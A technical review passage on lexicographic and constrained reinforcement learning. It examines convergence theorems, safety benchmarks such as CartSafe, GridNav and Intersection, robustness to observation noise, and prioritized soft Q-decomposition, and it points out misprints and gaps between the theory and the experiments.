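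Lu and colleagues use the same two kinds of regularisation. Their basic method nearly solves a regularised problem for each multiplier before changing the multiplier. It needs on the order of $1/e^2$ policy-gradient evaluations, ignoring logarithmic factors, to get within an error $e$ of the optimum. A simpler version takes only one policy step per multiplier update. Small changes in the multiplier barely move the best response, so one step from the previous policy is enough to stay close to it. This version needs on the order of $1/e^5$ evaluations, or $1/e^{3.5}$ if the first policy is nearly optimal for the initial multiplier. On a constrained problem with two actions, an older method kept oscillating, while theirs converged to the optimum without violating the constraint.

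In the comparison by Lu and colleagues, a 2024 method by Müller and co-authors needs order $1/e^{10}$ for an error of $e$ and works only for episodes of fixed length. A 2026 method by Mondal and Aggarwal needs $1/e^4$ but handles only one constraint. For an error of 0.01, $1/e^{10}$ is $10^{20}$, $1/e^{3.5}$ is $10^7$ and $1/e^2$ is $10^4$, ignoring constant factors. The main theorems of Lu and colleagues assume exact policy evaluation, so these figures don't include the experience needed to estimate values.

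These results take the constraint levels as given, so they do not transfer directly to LA2C and LPPO. A lexicographic agent has to learn the levels, and errors in one level carry over to the next objective. A designer could run such a method once per objective with a small fixed tolerance, but the slack would then be at most the tolerance, and the constants hidden in the rates grow as the slack shrinks.

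### Rates, safety during training and deep networks

Theorem 3 gives no convergence rate. The proof of Corollary 2 includes a bound for a finite number of updates, but only for a single reward, and the induction uses only the bound's limit. Even where the theorem holds, useful behaviour may therefore take a very long time to appear, as in the example with B and C.

The theorem does not cover safety during training either. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (2020) criticises Lagrangian methods in general on this point and argues for respecting the constraint throughout training. A multiplier rises only after violations occur, and the policy then needs time to respond. In one run by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, a multiplier passed its critical value after about 382,000 rollouts of ten steps each, but the policy did not switch until about 390,000.

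The convergence guarantees for neural networks are narrow. Corollary 1 applies only to linear critics, and Corollary 2 applies to networks with one hidden layer. The proof of Corollary 2 keeps the weights within a fixed distance of their random initial values and compares the network with a linear approximation around those values. The error vanishes only as the width goes to infinity. Neither corollary covers networks with two hidden layers, which Skalse and colleagues used in two of their three safety tests.

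## Safety tests of lexicographic Q-learning, A2C and PPO

Most of the evidence on how LDQN, LA2C and LPPO behave with deep networks and limited training comes from the 2022 paper. The convergence results don't establish this. Skalse and colleagues trained the three algorithms on three simulated tasks, each with a cost for unsafe behaviour and a reward for performance. The agents' first priority was to minimise the cost, and their second was to maximise the reward.

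### Rivals with different targets

For comparison, Skalse and colleagues ran three algorithms for constrained reinforcement learning. RCPO maximises the reward while keeping the expected cost below a limit. AproPO looks for a policy whose expected reward and expected cost both fall within set ranges. VaR_AC maximises the reward while limiting the probability that the cost exceeds a set value. Ordinary DQN, ordinary A2C and a random agent served as reference points. Each algorithm ran ten times in each task, and the three constrained ones had these limits:

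| Task | RCPO: expected cost | AproPO: expected reward and cost | VaR_AC: cost in at least 95% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartSafe | at most 10 | 90 to 350, and 0 to 10 | under 10 |
| GridNav | at most 5 | 90 to 100, and 0 to 5 | under 5 |
| Intersection | at most 1 | 9 to 10, and 0 to 1 | under 1 |

Similar-looking limits in the same row impose different requirements. Suppose a policy in CartSafe has a cost of 0 in 90 per cent of episodes and 60 in the other 10 per cent. Its average cost is 6, which is within RCPO's limit, but it violates VaR_AC's limit, which allows the cost to exceed 10 in at most 5 per cent of episodes. It meets AproPO's requirements if its average reward is at least 90, and AproPO does not optimise for reward beyond that.

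A policy with a cost of 9 in every episode satisfies all three cost limits, but a lexicographic agent should reject it if a cost of zero is attainable. So if RCPO ends up with a higher cost than LPPO, it may still have met its limit. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithms are designed to find slightly different policies, but consider them similar enough to compare. They published the results as learning curves and drawings of the agents' paths, without tables of numbers, so the comparisons below are rough.

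### CartSafe

In CartSafe the agent receives more reward the higher it keeps the pole, and it incurs a cost when the cart leaves the safe region. The three lexicographic algorithms, RCPO and AproPO all learned fairly safe policies, while VaR_AC did less well. Of the safer algorithms, LDQN received the most reward, about as much as ordinary DQN and A2C, followed by RCPO and AproPO, and then LA2C and LPPO.

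Skalse and colleagues attribute the low reward of LA2C and LPPO to their more aggressive reduction of the cost. This can't be the whole explanation, because CartSafe allows policies that earn a high reward and never leave the safe region, as the paper's supplementary material notes. A lexicographically optimal policy must therefore do both. LA2C and LPPO were good at the first objective, staying inside the region, but earned little reward, which was the second. LDQN had the opposite problem, since its cart sometimes left the region.

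The theory suggests two possible reasons for the low reward. The first is that the multiplier may have stayed too high. It rises quickly when safety falls short but can fall only slowly, because the margin never exceeds the tolerance, so a few bad batches early in training could leave the second objective with little influence. The second is that an agent may have reached a local optimum, a cautious way of moving the cart from which every small change towards better balancing also makes the cart more likely to leave the region. A plot of the multiplier during training would help to tell these apart, since the first explanation requires it to stay high.

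### GridNav

GridNav is a large grid with a goal region and unsafe squares. The agent earns a reward for reaching the goal quickly and incurs a cost for entering an unsafe square. At each step, the environment moves the agent in a random direction with probability 0.1, so the agent can land on an unsafe square even when its chosen action would have avoided it.

LDQN was the safest algorithm here but earned no reward. The drawings show it mostly staying near its starting square. LA2C, LPPO, RCPO and VaR_AC were about equally safe. Of these four, LA2C and LPPO earned the most reward, VaR_AC earned a fairly high reward, and RCPO earned a low one. AproPO did badly on both safety and reward.

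Under strict priority, LDQN ranks first because it had the lowest cost. LA2C and LPPO were reasonably safe and also reached the goal, but they rank above LDQN only if the tolerance is large enough to treat the difference in cost as a tie.

Standing still may be the correct solution. If the random moves go in four directions with equal probability, a step beside one unsafe square has a 2.5 per cent chance of ending on it, and a route with ten such steps has a 22 per cent chance of at least one entry. If every route to the goal is like this and the starting square is far from danger, a strictly safety-first agent should stay where it is. If some route is as safe as staying, LDQN failed to find it. The lowest attainable cost would show which is true. A planner could compute it for a grid like this, but Skalse and colleagues don't report it.

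LDQN's tolerance may also have contributed to its low reward in GridNav. The tolerance there was 5 per cent of the best Q-value, which is close to zero in a safe square if the safety values are minus the expected cost. The reward then hardly affects the agent's choices. But the tolerance can't be the only reason, because LDQN earned a high reward in CartSafe with a tolerance of just 0.1 per cent of the best value.

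The tolerance formula in the list of settings also probably contains a misprint, because it multiplies the best Q-value by 0.05 without taking the absolute value. If the best value is −10, the tolerance is −0.5, and no action can pass the filter, which requires a value of at least −9.5. A more general passage in the same paper takes the absolute value, and presumably the program does too.

### Intersection

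In the third task, the agent drives a car through an intersection with dense traffic. It receives a reward of 10 for reaching its destination and a cost of 1 for each collision. Every algorithm had about the same collision cost as the random agent, but they learned to earn more reward. Among the constrained and lexicographic algorithms, LA2C and RCPO earned the most, roughly as much as ordinary DQN and A2C.

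Skalse and colleagues conclude that if the first objective is too difficult, their algorithms "fail gracefully" by optimising the second. This is fair when the first objective really is unachievable. If no policy could avoid more collisions than random driving, all policies would tie on safety, and reaching the destination should decide between them.

The same result can look like the worst way for a method meant to put safety first to fail. If some policy does avoid more collisions, the agent failed to find it and went on to improve its performance as if it had already solved the safety problem. Someone who watched only the reward would see a car getting better at reaching its destination, although it crashes as often as one that drives at random.

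The algorithms don't check whether the agent has learned to be safe. LA2C and LPPO record a safety level once it has stopped changing, even if it never moved from that of a random agent. In LDQN, if the network doesn't distinguish safe actions from dangerous ones, their estimated safety values are close together and the agent chooses between them by reward. A designer would have to add a check, such as comparing the recorded safety level with that of a random agent before training on the second objective.

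The baselines don't help much in judging how hard the task is, because their cost limits were so different. VaR_AC's constraint required a cost under 1 at least 95 per cent of the time, which without discounting means no collision in at least 95 per cent of episodes. RCPO's limit allowed an average of one collision per episode. If a collision ends the episode, no policy can exceed that limit, so it had no effect on what RCPO learned.

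Lexicographic agents had learned to drive through intersections before. Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a deep network with thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, which caps objectives at levels fixed in advance. Their agent learned to drive on multilane roads and at intersections, yielding and changing lanes according to traffic rules, and could then drive on a ring road without further training. Adding auxiliary features greatly reduced the amount of experience the network needed. Deshpande, Vaufreydaz and Spalanzani (2021), in *Navigation in Urban Environments Amongst Pedestrians Using Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same kind of algorithm to driving among pedestrians in the CARLA simulator. These results make it less likely that ranking the objectives kept agents from avoiding collisions in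 Intersection, but they don't prove that the collisions were avoidable, because both studies used different simulators or traffic.

### More rewards, looser tolerances and other variants

Skalse and colleagues also measured how learning time grows with the number of rewards. They generated random multi-objective MDPs with 256 or 512 states and four actions, 30 for each setting, and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the rewards. They tested lexicographic Q-learning, Expected SARSA and Double Q-learning, as well as LA2C and LPPO, and counted the episodes until each algorithm's average reward per episode stabilized. The episode count grew more slowly than the number of rewards, which they take as a sign that the algorithms can handle many objectives.

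That conclusion is limited because the test measured when the rewards settled, not whether they settled at the right values. An agent that quickly settles on a wrong policy would still score well. This is a particular worry for LA2C and LPPO because their learning rates get closer together as objectives are added, so the agent might well settle before the ranking of objectives has taken effect.

For the Q-learning methods, the slow growth results partly from the set-up. With four actions, the filter can remove at most three in any state, so at most three objectives can narrow the choice there. A problem with many tied actions in each state would be a harder test of a long list of priorities.

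A second study varied LDQN's tolerance in CartSafe from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Performance changed fairly gradually with the tolerance, which is better than the theory guarantees. At a discount factor of 0.99, a tolerance of 1 per action permits a total loss of $1/(1-0.99) = 100$ in safety, ten times the limit on expected cost set for RCPO in the same task. This is the worst case, in which the agent gives up the full tolerance at every step. The agent has little to gain by doing that in CartSafe, where high reward and safety are compatible. The study would be more informative in a task like GridNav, where different algorithms achieved the lowest cost and the highest reward.

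The third study, which compared simultaneous and sequential training in CartSafe, also varied whether the loss included second-order derivatives. Both choices had only a modest effect. LA2C earned more reward than LPPO, although LPPO has the stronger theoretical guarantee, a global optimum instead of a local one. CartSafe does not satisfy the conditions of either guarantee.

### How far the experiments were from the theorems

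Some of the departures have already come up. Together, they affect almost every condition that the designer controls:

| What the theory requires | What the experiments used |
|---|---|
| Exploration that falls to zero (Q-learning) | A random action 5 per cent of the time, throughout |
| Learning rates whose squares have a finite sum | A constant rate of 0.01 in the tabular runs |
| A tolerance smaller than the relevant gaps in value | 0.1, 1 or 5 per cent of the best current estimate |
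| One table entry per state and action (Q-learning) | In LDQN, a neural network trained on a store of up to 100,000 past steps |
| Linear critics (LA2C) or networks with one hidden layer (LPPO) | Two hidden layers of 24 units in CartSafe and of 512 in Intersection |
| Separate, shrinking rates for critics, policy and multipliers | The Adam optimiser, with one listed rate of 0.001 or 0.01 per task |

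Constant exploration affects safety the most. In an episode of 100 steps, an agent that acts at random 5 per cent of the time takes about five random actions, however well it has learned. Near the edge of the safe region, a single random action can cause a cost. The policy in the theorem eventually stops exploring, and from then on it incurs no cost from random actions.

With so many differences, the experiments neither confirm nor refute the theorems. Each step of LPPO amounts to a step of ordinary PPO with a sensible weight on the cost, so a success such as LPPO's reward in GridNav could be due to that weighting alone. An ordinary PPO agent with a well-chosen fixed weight would have been a useful control.

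Nobody appears to have published an independent repeat of the three safety tests. Torquet Luna tried the released code but didn't reproduce the results. Qiu and colleagues ran LPPO on navigation tasks as a baseline for their own projection method. The most substantial later use of the algorithms comes from a group that includes two of the 2022 paper's authors.

### Robustness as the second objective

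A policy that is safe in training can become dangerous when its sensors are noisy. Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues (2022), in *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives*, address this by ranking robustness to noise below the ordinary reward. The agent sees the true state while it learns. After training, a noisy sensor reports state $y$ with probability $T(y \mid x)$ when the true state is $x$, so the agent effectively follows the disturbed policy

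$$\langle \pi, T\rangle(x,u) = \sum_y T(y \mid x)\,\pi(y,u)$$

where $u$ is an action. The return lost to the noise, $J(\pi) - J(\langle\pi,T\rangle)$, is the robustness regret, and a policy with a regret of zero is maximally robust.

A small example shows why robustness shouldn't come first. Suppose there are two equally likely states, and the correct action is "left" in one and "right" in the other. Each correct action earns 1. A policy that is correct 90 per cent of the time earns 0.9 per step. If the sensor reports one of the two states at random, this policy earns 0.5, so its regret is 0.4 per step. A policy that always goes left earns 0.5 with or without noise because it ignores its observations. It is therefore maximally robust, but it does no better than guessing.

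Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that every such constant policy is maximally robust, whatever the noise. Policies that the noise leaves unchanged are also maximally robust, as are policies whose disturbed actions are on average as good as their intended ones in every state. Each of these sets contains the one before it, and the larger sets are more useful because they are more likely to contain a policy that also earns a high reward.

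Their algorithm, LRPG, uses the update of LA2C and LPPO with two objectives. The first is the return. The second penalises the policy for differing from its disturbed version under some assumed noise $\tilde T$, with $p(x)$ as the probability of being in state $x$:

$$K_2(\theta) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\tfrac12\,\big\|\pi_\theta(x) - \langle\pi_\theta, \tilde T\rangle(x)\big\|^2$$

In the example, the policy that is correct 90 per cent of the time has action probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the noise turns both into 0.5. The penalty is $\tfrac12(0.4^2 + 0.4^2) = 0.16$. To reduce it, the policy has to make its action probabilities more similar in states that the sensor might confuse. The ranking is supposed to allow this only where it reduces reward very little, for example where an agent can pass an obstacle equally well on either side and so can choose the same side in similar states.

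### A guarantee on the same foundations

Theorem 2 of Jarne Ornia and colleagues states that if an algorithm such as A2C or PPO finds the policy with the highest return, LRPG finds the most robust policy among those whose return is within $\epsilon$ of the highest. If the original algorithm finds only a local optimum, so does LRPG. The tolerance $\epsilon$ applies to the return of the whole policy. As printed, the theorem's condition is $K_1^* \ge K_1(\theta) - \epsilon$, which every policy satisfies because $K_1^*$ is the maximum return. The problem statement earlier in the paper gives the inequality in the correct direction.

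The proof relies on Theorem 3 of Skalse and colleagues, which requires all objectives to have the same form, but these two don't. Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue that this is harmless because both objectives are invex, so their weighted sum must be too. That doesn't follow, and the 2022 proof contains the same error. The earlier repair, which replaces the weighted sum with a single combined reward, doesn't work here because the penalty depends on the policy's probabilities in several states at once, so no single-step reward can reproduce it.

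The separate proof that the penalty itself goes to zero is better supported, since it uses a standard result on stochastic approximation. But it requires a policy with an independent parameter for every state and action, so it doesn't cover the convolutional networks used in the experiments.

### Results in MiniGrid

Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested LRPG on three small grid tasks from MiniGrid. In LavaGap and LavaCrossing, the agent has to reach a target without stepping into lava. In DynamicObstacles, it has to avoid moving obstacles. The agent observes a seven-by-seven square of cells in front of it, coded as integers that the noise changes. Uniform noise could shift them by up to 2, or 1.5 in LavaCrossing.

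The table gives the median reward of ten training runs, each evaluated over 100 episodes. "LR" marks the lexicographic versions, here trained with the uniform noise as $\tilde T$. SA-PPO is an earlier robust version of PPO that trains against worst-case disturbances.

| Task | Noise | PPO | LR-PPO | SA-PPO | A2C | LR-A2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap | none | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
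| LavaGap | uniform | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| LavaCrossing | none | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| LavaCrossing | uniform | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| DynamicObstacles | none | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| DynamicObstacles | uniform | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.43 |

The lexicographic versions lost little reward without noise and kept much more than the standard versions when noise was added. The largest gain was in DynamicObstacles, where noise cut PPO's reward to 0.23 but LR-PPO's only to 0.77. The gains also didn't depend on knowing the noise exactly. LR-PPO trained with normally distributed noise and tested with uniform noise scored 0.93, 0.89 and 0.61 on the three tasks. Jarne Ornia and colleagues think the advantage over SA-PPO probably depends heavily on the problem.

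A second objective uses the Q-function to penalise only those disturbances that make the agent's actions worse. It has no convergence proof, but it raised the reward of LR-A2C in DynamicObstacles under uniform noise from 0.43 to 0.56, and it did not reduce the reward without noise.

It is less clear that the ranking produced these gains. The paper sets the tolerance to $0.99\,\hat k_1$, where $\hat k_1$ is the best recorded return, and describes this as a way of staying close to the original objective. But its update rule raises the multiplier only when the return falls below $\hat k_1$ minus the tolerance. If the program follows this formula as printed, the multiplier does nothing until the return falls below 1 per cent of the recorded best. The intended tolerance was presumably $0.01\,\hat k_1$.

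Even with the intended tolerance, the multiplier would have moved slowly. The weights on reward and robustness start at 2 and 1, the multiplier starts at 0, and its learning rate is 0.001. If the return stays 0.1 below the permitted level, the multiplier rises by 0.0001 per update, so raising the weight on reward from 2 to 3 takes ten thousand updates. Over a short run, the algorithm is close to an ordinary weighted sum, with reward weighted twice as heavily as robustness. The comparison doesn't include a PPO agent with the same penalty at a fixed weight, so it can't separate the benefit of the ranking from that of the penalty. Two of the noise-free results also miss a 1 per cent tolerance. LR-PPO is 2 per cent below PPO in LavaCrossing, and LR-A2C is 3 per cent below A2C in DynamicObstacles, though differences between runs could account for these gaps.

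Jarne Ornia and colleagues also left the robustness term out for the first third of training. The rewards in these tasks are sparse, so an agent gets almost no signal from the first objective until it has reached the target at least once. When both objectives were active from the start, many runs ended in a constant policy that was perfectly robust but never solved the task. The agents optimised the lower-priority objective because they had no useful signal from the higher one. The same mechanism could explain the result in Intersection, where the agents made progress on reward but none on safety. Delaying the second objective solved the problem in MiniGrid, but it gave up part of the simultaneous training that LA2C and LPPO were designed for.

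### Safety first as an order of training

*Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) takes the sequential approach further in robot control. It studies problems in which a robot has to complete its whole journey safely with at least a given probability, at the lowest possible cost. The usual formulation counts the cost of all journeys, including failed ones, so a robot that needs to succeed only 60 per cent of the time can save energy by not setting out on some journeys. The paper removes this incentive by counting only the cost of successful journeys.

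Their test problem is a simulated vehicle on a field of ten by ten units. It has 15 steps to reach a target without touching an obstacle, and its cost is the total speed it uses. They solved the problem by dynamic programming on a fine grid, and also with soft actor-critic, an actor-critic method that rewards the policy for staying random. The learner had trouble with the sparse reward, since it receives a bonus $\lambda$ only at the end of a successful journey. They therefore trained it in three stages:

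1. The vehicle starts from random positions with a large $\lambda$, so that it learns to reach the target safely from anywhere.
2. It trains from its actual starting position, still with a large $\lambda$.
3. The program lowers $\lambda$ while the vehicle succeeds more often than required, until the success rate is about 60 per cent.

Schmid and colleagues call this a lexicographic learning framework, but the ranking applies only to the order of training, because the final policy is supposed to give up safety for lower cost until it reaches the limit. Unlike in GridNav, a vehicle that stays near its starting position fails the safety objective, so the first stage can't end with the kind of policy that LDQN learned in GridNav.

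The table shows the average cost of successful journeys in four environments, each with a required success rate of 60 per cent.

| Environment | Usual formulation, dynamic programming | New formulation, dynamic programming | New formulation, soft actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 16.38 | 16.23 | 15.30 |
| Simple-Slit | 16.23 | 14.31 | 16.30 |
| Zigzag | 13.30 | 12.63 | 14.45 |
| Balls | 9.21 | 7.04 | 9.31 |

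The learned policy had a lower cost than the one from dynamic programming in the simplest environment, where the grid and the limited choice of actions may have held dynamic programming back. In the other three environments, the learned policy's cost was between 14 and 32 per cent higher. It also did slightly worse there than the usual formulation, so learning the policy removed the entire benefit of the new formulation.

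The failure is clearest in Simple-Slit, where the vehicle can take a short route through a narrow gap in the obstacle or a longer, safer route around it. The learner never used the gap. Schmid and colleagues take this as a sign of a local optimum, and suggest that the conservative routes may be due to the order of training, which starts from the safest policy and moves toward the final one. Once the vehicle has learned to go around the obstacle, small changes to its path lead into the obstacle before they reach the gap.

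Skalse and colleagues expected sequential training to reach a correct solution, and objected only that it could be slow and waste experience. In CartSafe, the only task in which they compared it with simultaneous training, the choice made little difference. The Simple-Slit result suggests that sequential training may also get stuck when the safest and the lowest-cost behaviour follow separate routes. This is still a conjecture, because the sparse reward or the small networks, which had two hidden layers of 32 units, could also have kept the learner from finding the gap. One could test the conjecture by starting the same learner from a low-cost, risky policy and raising $\lambda$ until the success rate reaches 60 per cent. If the learner then uses the gap, the order of training caused the original failure.

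## Prioritized soft Q-decomposition

Schmid and colleagues trained a single policy in stages, starting from the safest behaviour. Prioritized soft Q-decomposition (PSQD) also follows the order of priority, but it keeps a separate Q-function for each objective and combines them when the agent chooses an action. Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023) designed it, in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, to handle continuous actions and reuse earlier training. Lexicographic Q-learning has to check every action in turn, which is impossible with continuous actions such as the positions of a robot's joints. Reusing training means that an agent that can already avoid an obstacle needn't start again when its designer adds a goal to reach.

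The idea has a precedent in robot control. An arm with more joints than it needs can move its elbow while its hand stays still, and a controller can use these spare movements, called the null space, for a second task. *Towards Task-Prioritized Policy Composition* (Rietz, 2022) proposed a counterpart for learned policies. In PSQD, this is the action indifference space, the set of actions that are good enough for the more important objective.

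### Adding up separate Q-functions

PSQD builds on an older way of dividing up an agent. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave each reward its own subagent. Every subagent learns a Q-function for its reward and reports its values to a central arbiter, which takes the action with the highest sum:

$$Q_\Sigma(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^n Q_i(s,a)$$

Russell and Zimdars showed that the result is globally optimal if the subagents learn with SARSA, but not if they learn with Q-learning. For example, suppose a delivery robot serves two customers. It can pick up a small parcel for each, worth 6 to each customer, or drive to a depot and load one customer's large parcel, worth 10 to that customer. Under Q-learning, each subagent values the depot at 10 because its update assumes that the robot will load its own customer's parcel. These values sum to 20, more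 than the 12 for the small parcels, so the robot drives to the depot and earns only 10. SARSA learns the values of what the robot actually does at the depot, 10 for one customer and 0 for the other, so the robot picks up the small parcels instead. Q-learning's error is known as the illusion of control, and it reappears in PSQD's experiments.

A sum of Q-functions has no priorities. If one reward is large enough, it outweighs all the others, as in any weighted sum.

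### Soft Q-functions

The "soft" in the name refers to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which pays the agent for being unpredictable. The agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^\infty \gamma^t\big(r_t + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\big)\right], \qquad \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ is zero if the agent always takes the same action and highest if it takes all actions equally often. Rietz and colleagues leave out the weight $\alpha$, because multiplying the rewards by a constant has the same effect as changing it. The optimal policy and its values are then

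$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a), \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

with an integral in place of the sum if actions are continuous. Compared with ordinary Q-learning, the log of summed exponentials replaces the maximum.

If three actions have soft values of 0, −0.5 and −10, the policy takes them with probabilities of 0.62, 0.38 and 0.00003. The state's value is 0.47, which is higher than the best action's value of 0 because it includes the reward for randomness.

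A soft learner keeps trying all the good actions and so learns their values, whereas an ordinary learner can settle on one and neglect the rest. This matters when objectives are ranked, because the second objective can only use alternatives that the first Q-function rates correctly. Soft Q-learning, which Haarnoja and co-authors introduced in 2017, applies the idea to continuous actions by training a second network to sample actions from the soft policy.

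### Turning a priority into minus infinity

Rietz and colleagues call the objectives subtasks and give each of them except the last a tolerance $\varepsilon_i$. It applies to one action in one state. An indicator records whether an action is close enough to the best:

$$c_i(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \max_{a'} Q_i(s,a') - Q_i(s,a) \le \varepsilon_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The actions with $c_i(s,a) = 1$ form the action indifference space of subtask $i$ in state $s$. An action is permitted if it belongs to the indifference spaces of all subtasks except the last.

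The next step is to take the logarithm. Since $\ln 1 = 0$ and $\ln x$ falls to minus infinity as $x$ approaches 0, $\ln c_i$ can take the place of $Q_i$ in the arbiter's sum:

$$Q_\succ(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \ln c_i(s,a) + Q_n(s,a)$$

For a permitted action this is simply $Q_n$, and for any other action it is minus infinity. The arbiter chooses actions with probability proportional to $\exp Q_\succ$, which gives

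$$\pi_\succ(a \mid s) \propto \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n-1} c_i(s,a)\right)\exp Q_n(s,a)$$

With two subtasks, three actions and a tolerance of 1, the calculation looks like this:

| Action | $Q_1$ | $Q_2$ | $\ln c_1$ | $Q_\succ$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.12 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.88 |
| 3 | −10 | 8 | $-\infty$ | $-\infty$ | 0 |

The sums $Q_1 + Q_2$ for the three actions are 1, 2.5 and −2, so ordinary Q-decomposition also picks action 2. But if the second reward is measured in units a tenth the size, $Q_2$ becomes 10, 30 and 80, the sums become 10, 29.5 and 70, and ordinary Q-decomposition picks action 3. PSQD still never takes action 3, and the change only makes it take action 2 almost every time.

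The protection works in only one direction. If $Q_1$ is ten times as large and the tolerance stays at 1, action 2 is 5 worse than the best action, so only action 1 remains. Rietz and colleagues describe lexicographic tasks as insensitive to the scale of the rewards, which is true when the tolerance is zero. A positive tolerance has to match the scale of its subtask.

The arbiter also takes action 1 in 12 per cent of cases, although action 2 is better for the second subtask. This lowers the expected value of $Q_2$ from 3 to 2.76. The entropy reward causes this drop, which shrinks as the task rewards get larger.

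### Choosing among infinitely many actions

With three actions, the arbiter can test each one. With continuous actions, it uses importance sampling. It draws a batch of candidates, discards those that fail any test, and picks one of the rest with probability proportional to $\exp Q_n$ divided by the density from which the candidate was drawn.

Sampling candidate actions uniformly works in two dimensions but fails for a robot arm. If 30 per cent of each joint's range is permitted and the arm has nine joints, only about one candidate in 50,000 is permitted. PSQD therefore draws candidates from the networks it trained to sample good actions for each subtask, since a good action for the first subtask is likely to lie in that subtask's indifference space.

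Estimating the best value of $Q_1$ from a batch of candidate actions usually gives too low a value, because the batch rarely contains the best action. If the true best value is 0 and the best candidate scores −0.4, a tolerance of 1 admits actions down to −1.4 instead of −1. When $Q_1$ is a safety objective, this error allows actions that are less safe than the tolerance was meant to permit.

### Training in stages

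PSQD training has three stages.

1. **Pre-training.** Soft Q-learning trains a separate agent on each subtask, with no constraints. The program keeps each agent's Q-function, its sampling network and a record of everything it experienced.
2. **Combination.** The arbiter uses the pre-trained functions as they are. With two subtasks it acts on $\ln c_1 + Q_2$. Rietz and colleagues call this zero-shot, since it needs no further training.
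3. **Adaptation.** The program retrains the second subtask using only actions that the first permits, then the third using only actions that the first two permit, and so on.

During adaptation, the Q-network for subtask $n$ learns to match the target

$$r_n(s,a) + \gamma \log \int_{\text{permitted in } s'} \exp Q_n(s',a')\,da'$$

This is the soft version of the update in lexicographic Q-learning. (The published loss function has the wrong sign in front of the next state's value.)

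Adaptation can run without new experience. The program goes through the pre-training record and discards every step whose action is now forbidden. The remaining steps are valid because the environment's response to an action doesn't depend on why the agent took it.

The filter keeps fewer steps when the subtasks conflict more. In the example, an agent trained on the second subtask alone takes action 3 about 99 per cent of the time, so the filter would keep only about 76 of 10,000 recorded visits to that state by the fully trained agent. It should keep a larger share of the real record, because experience from early in training is more varied, but the steps are scarcest where the two subtasks disagree. Rietz and colleagues acknowledge that offline adaptation reaches the optimum only if the filtered record covers the restricted problem well enough.

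The order of adaptation prevents a deadlock. Suppose the example has a third subtask, and the second also has a tolerance of 1. Under its pre-trained values, the second subtask allows only action 3, which the first forbids, so no action is left for the third. After adaptation, the best value of the second subtask counts only permitted actions. That value is 3 instead of 8, so action 2 satisfies both subtasks. Rietz and colleagues give the example of three subtasks that reward moving left, right and up, in that order of priority. The first overrides the second where they conflict, and the third then guides the choice among the actions that remain.

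A program must include the minus infinity from the first subtask when it computes the second subtask's best value. Discarding the data for action 3 leaves the network's old estimate of 8 in place, because no remaining step trains the network to change it.

### What the theorems prove

Theorem 3.1 of Rietz and colleagues concerns the last subtask, with all the higher ones already learned. Define an operator $\mathcal{T}$ that replaces a Q-function with its own update target:

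$$\mathcal{T}Q(s,a) = r_n(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\log \int_{\text{permitted in } s'} \exp Q(s',a')\,da'\right]$$

If the number of permitted actions is finite, repeatedly applying $\mathcal{T}$ to any Q-function on those actions converges to the soft Q-function of the optimal arbiter policy.

If two Q-functions differ by at most $e$ everywhere, the logs of their summed exponentials also differ by at most $e$, and multiplying by the discount factor $\gamma$ reduces this bound to $\gamma e$. Each application of $\mathcal{T}$ therefore multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, 459 applications reduce the error to at most 1 per cent of its original size. This proof requires $\gamma < 1$, but the paper's problem definition also allows $\gamma = 1$.

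One line in the derivation is wrong as printed. It splits the log of an integral over all actions into the log of the integral over permitted actions plus the log of the integral over forbidden actions. The second integral is zero, so its log would make the value of every state minus infinity. The two integrals should be added inside a single log, where the zero has no effect, and the conclusion is then correct.

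Three further results describe the same process in terms of the arbiter policy. First, the values of a fixed arbiter policy converge under repeated updates. Second, a new policy with probabilities proportional to $\exp Q_\succ$ is at least as good as the old one in every state. Third, alternating between these evaluation and improvement steps leads to the optimal arbiter policy if the last reward is bounded. The proofs reuse standard ones for maximum-entropy learning, because forbidding some actions only produces a problem with fewer actions.

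These results are weaker in one respect than the theorem for lexicographic Q-learning, because they assume that each update uses the exact average over next states. They therefore describe planning, as the proof of Wray and colleagues does, and don't account for learning rates, noise or exploration. They also take the higher-priority Q-functions as given. If the values in $Q_1$ wrongly imply that a crash is harmless, the resulting policy is guaranteed to be the best for the second subtask only among actions that include the crash.

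The arbiter results, too, assume finitely many actions, while both of the paper's experiments use continuous ones. The assumption bounds the entropy, which lies between 0 and $\ln k$ for $k$ actions but has no lower bound for continuous ones. An agent that chooses uniformly from an interval of width 0.01 has an entropy of −4.6, and a narrower interval gives a lower value.

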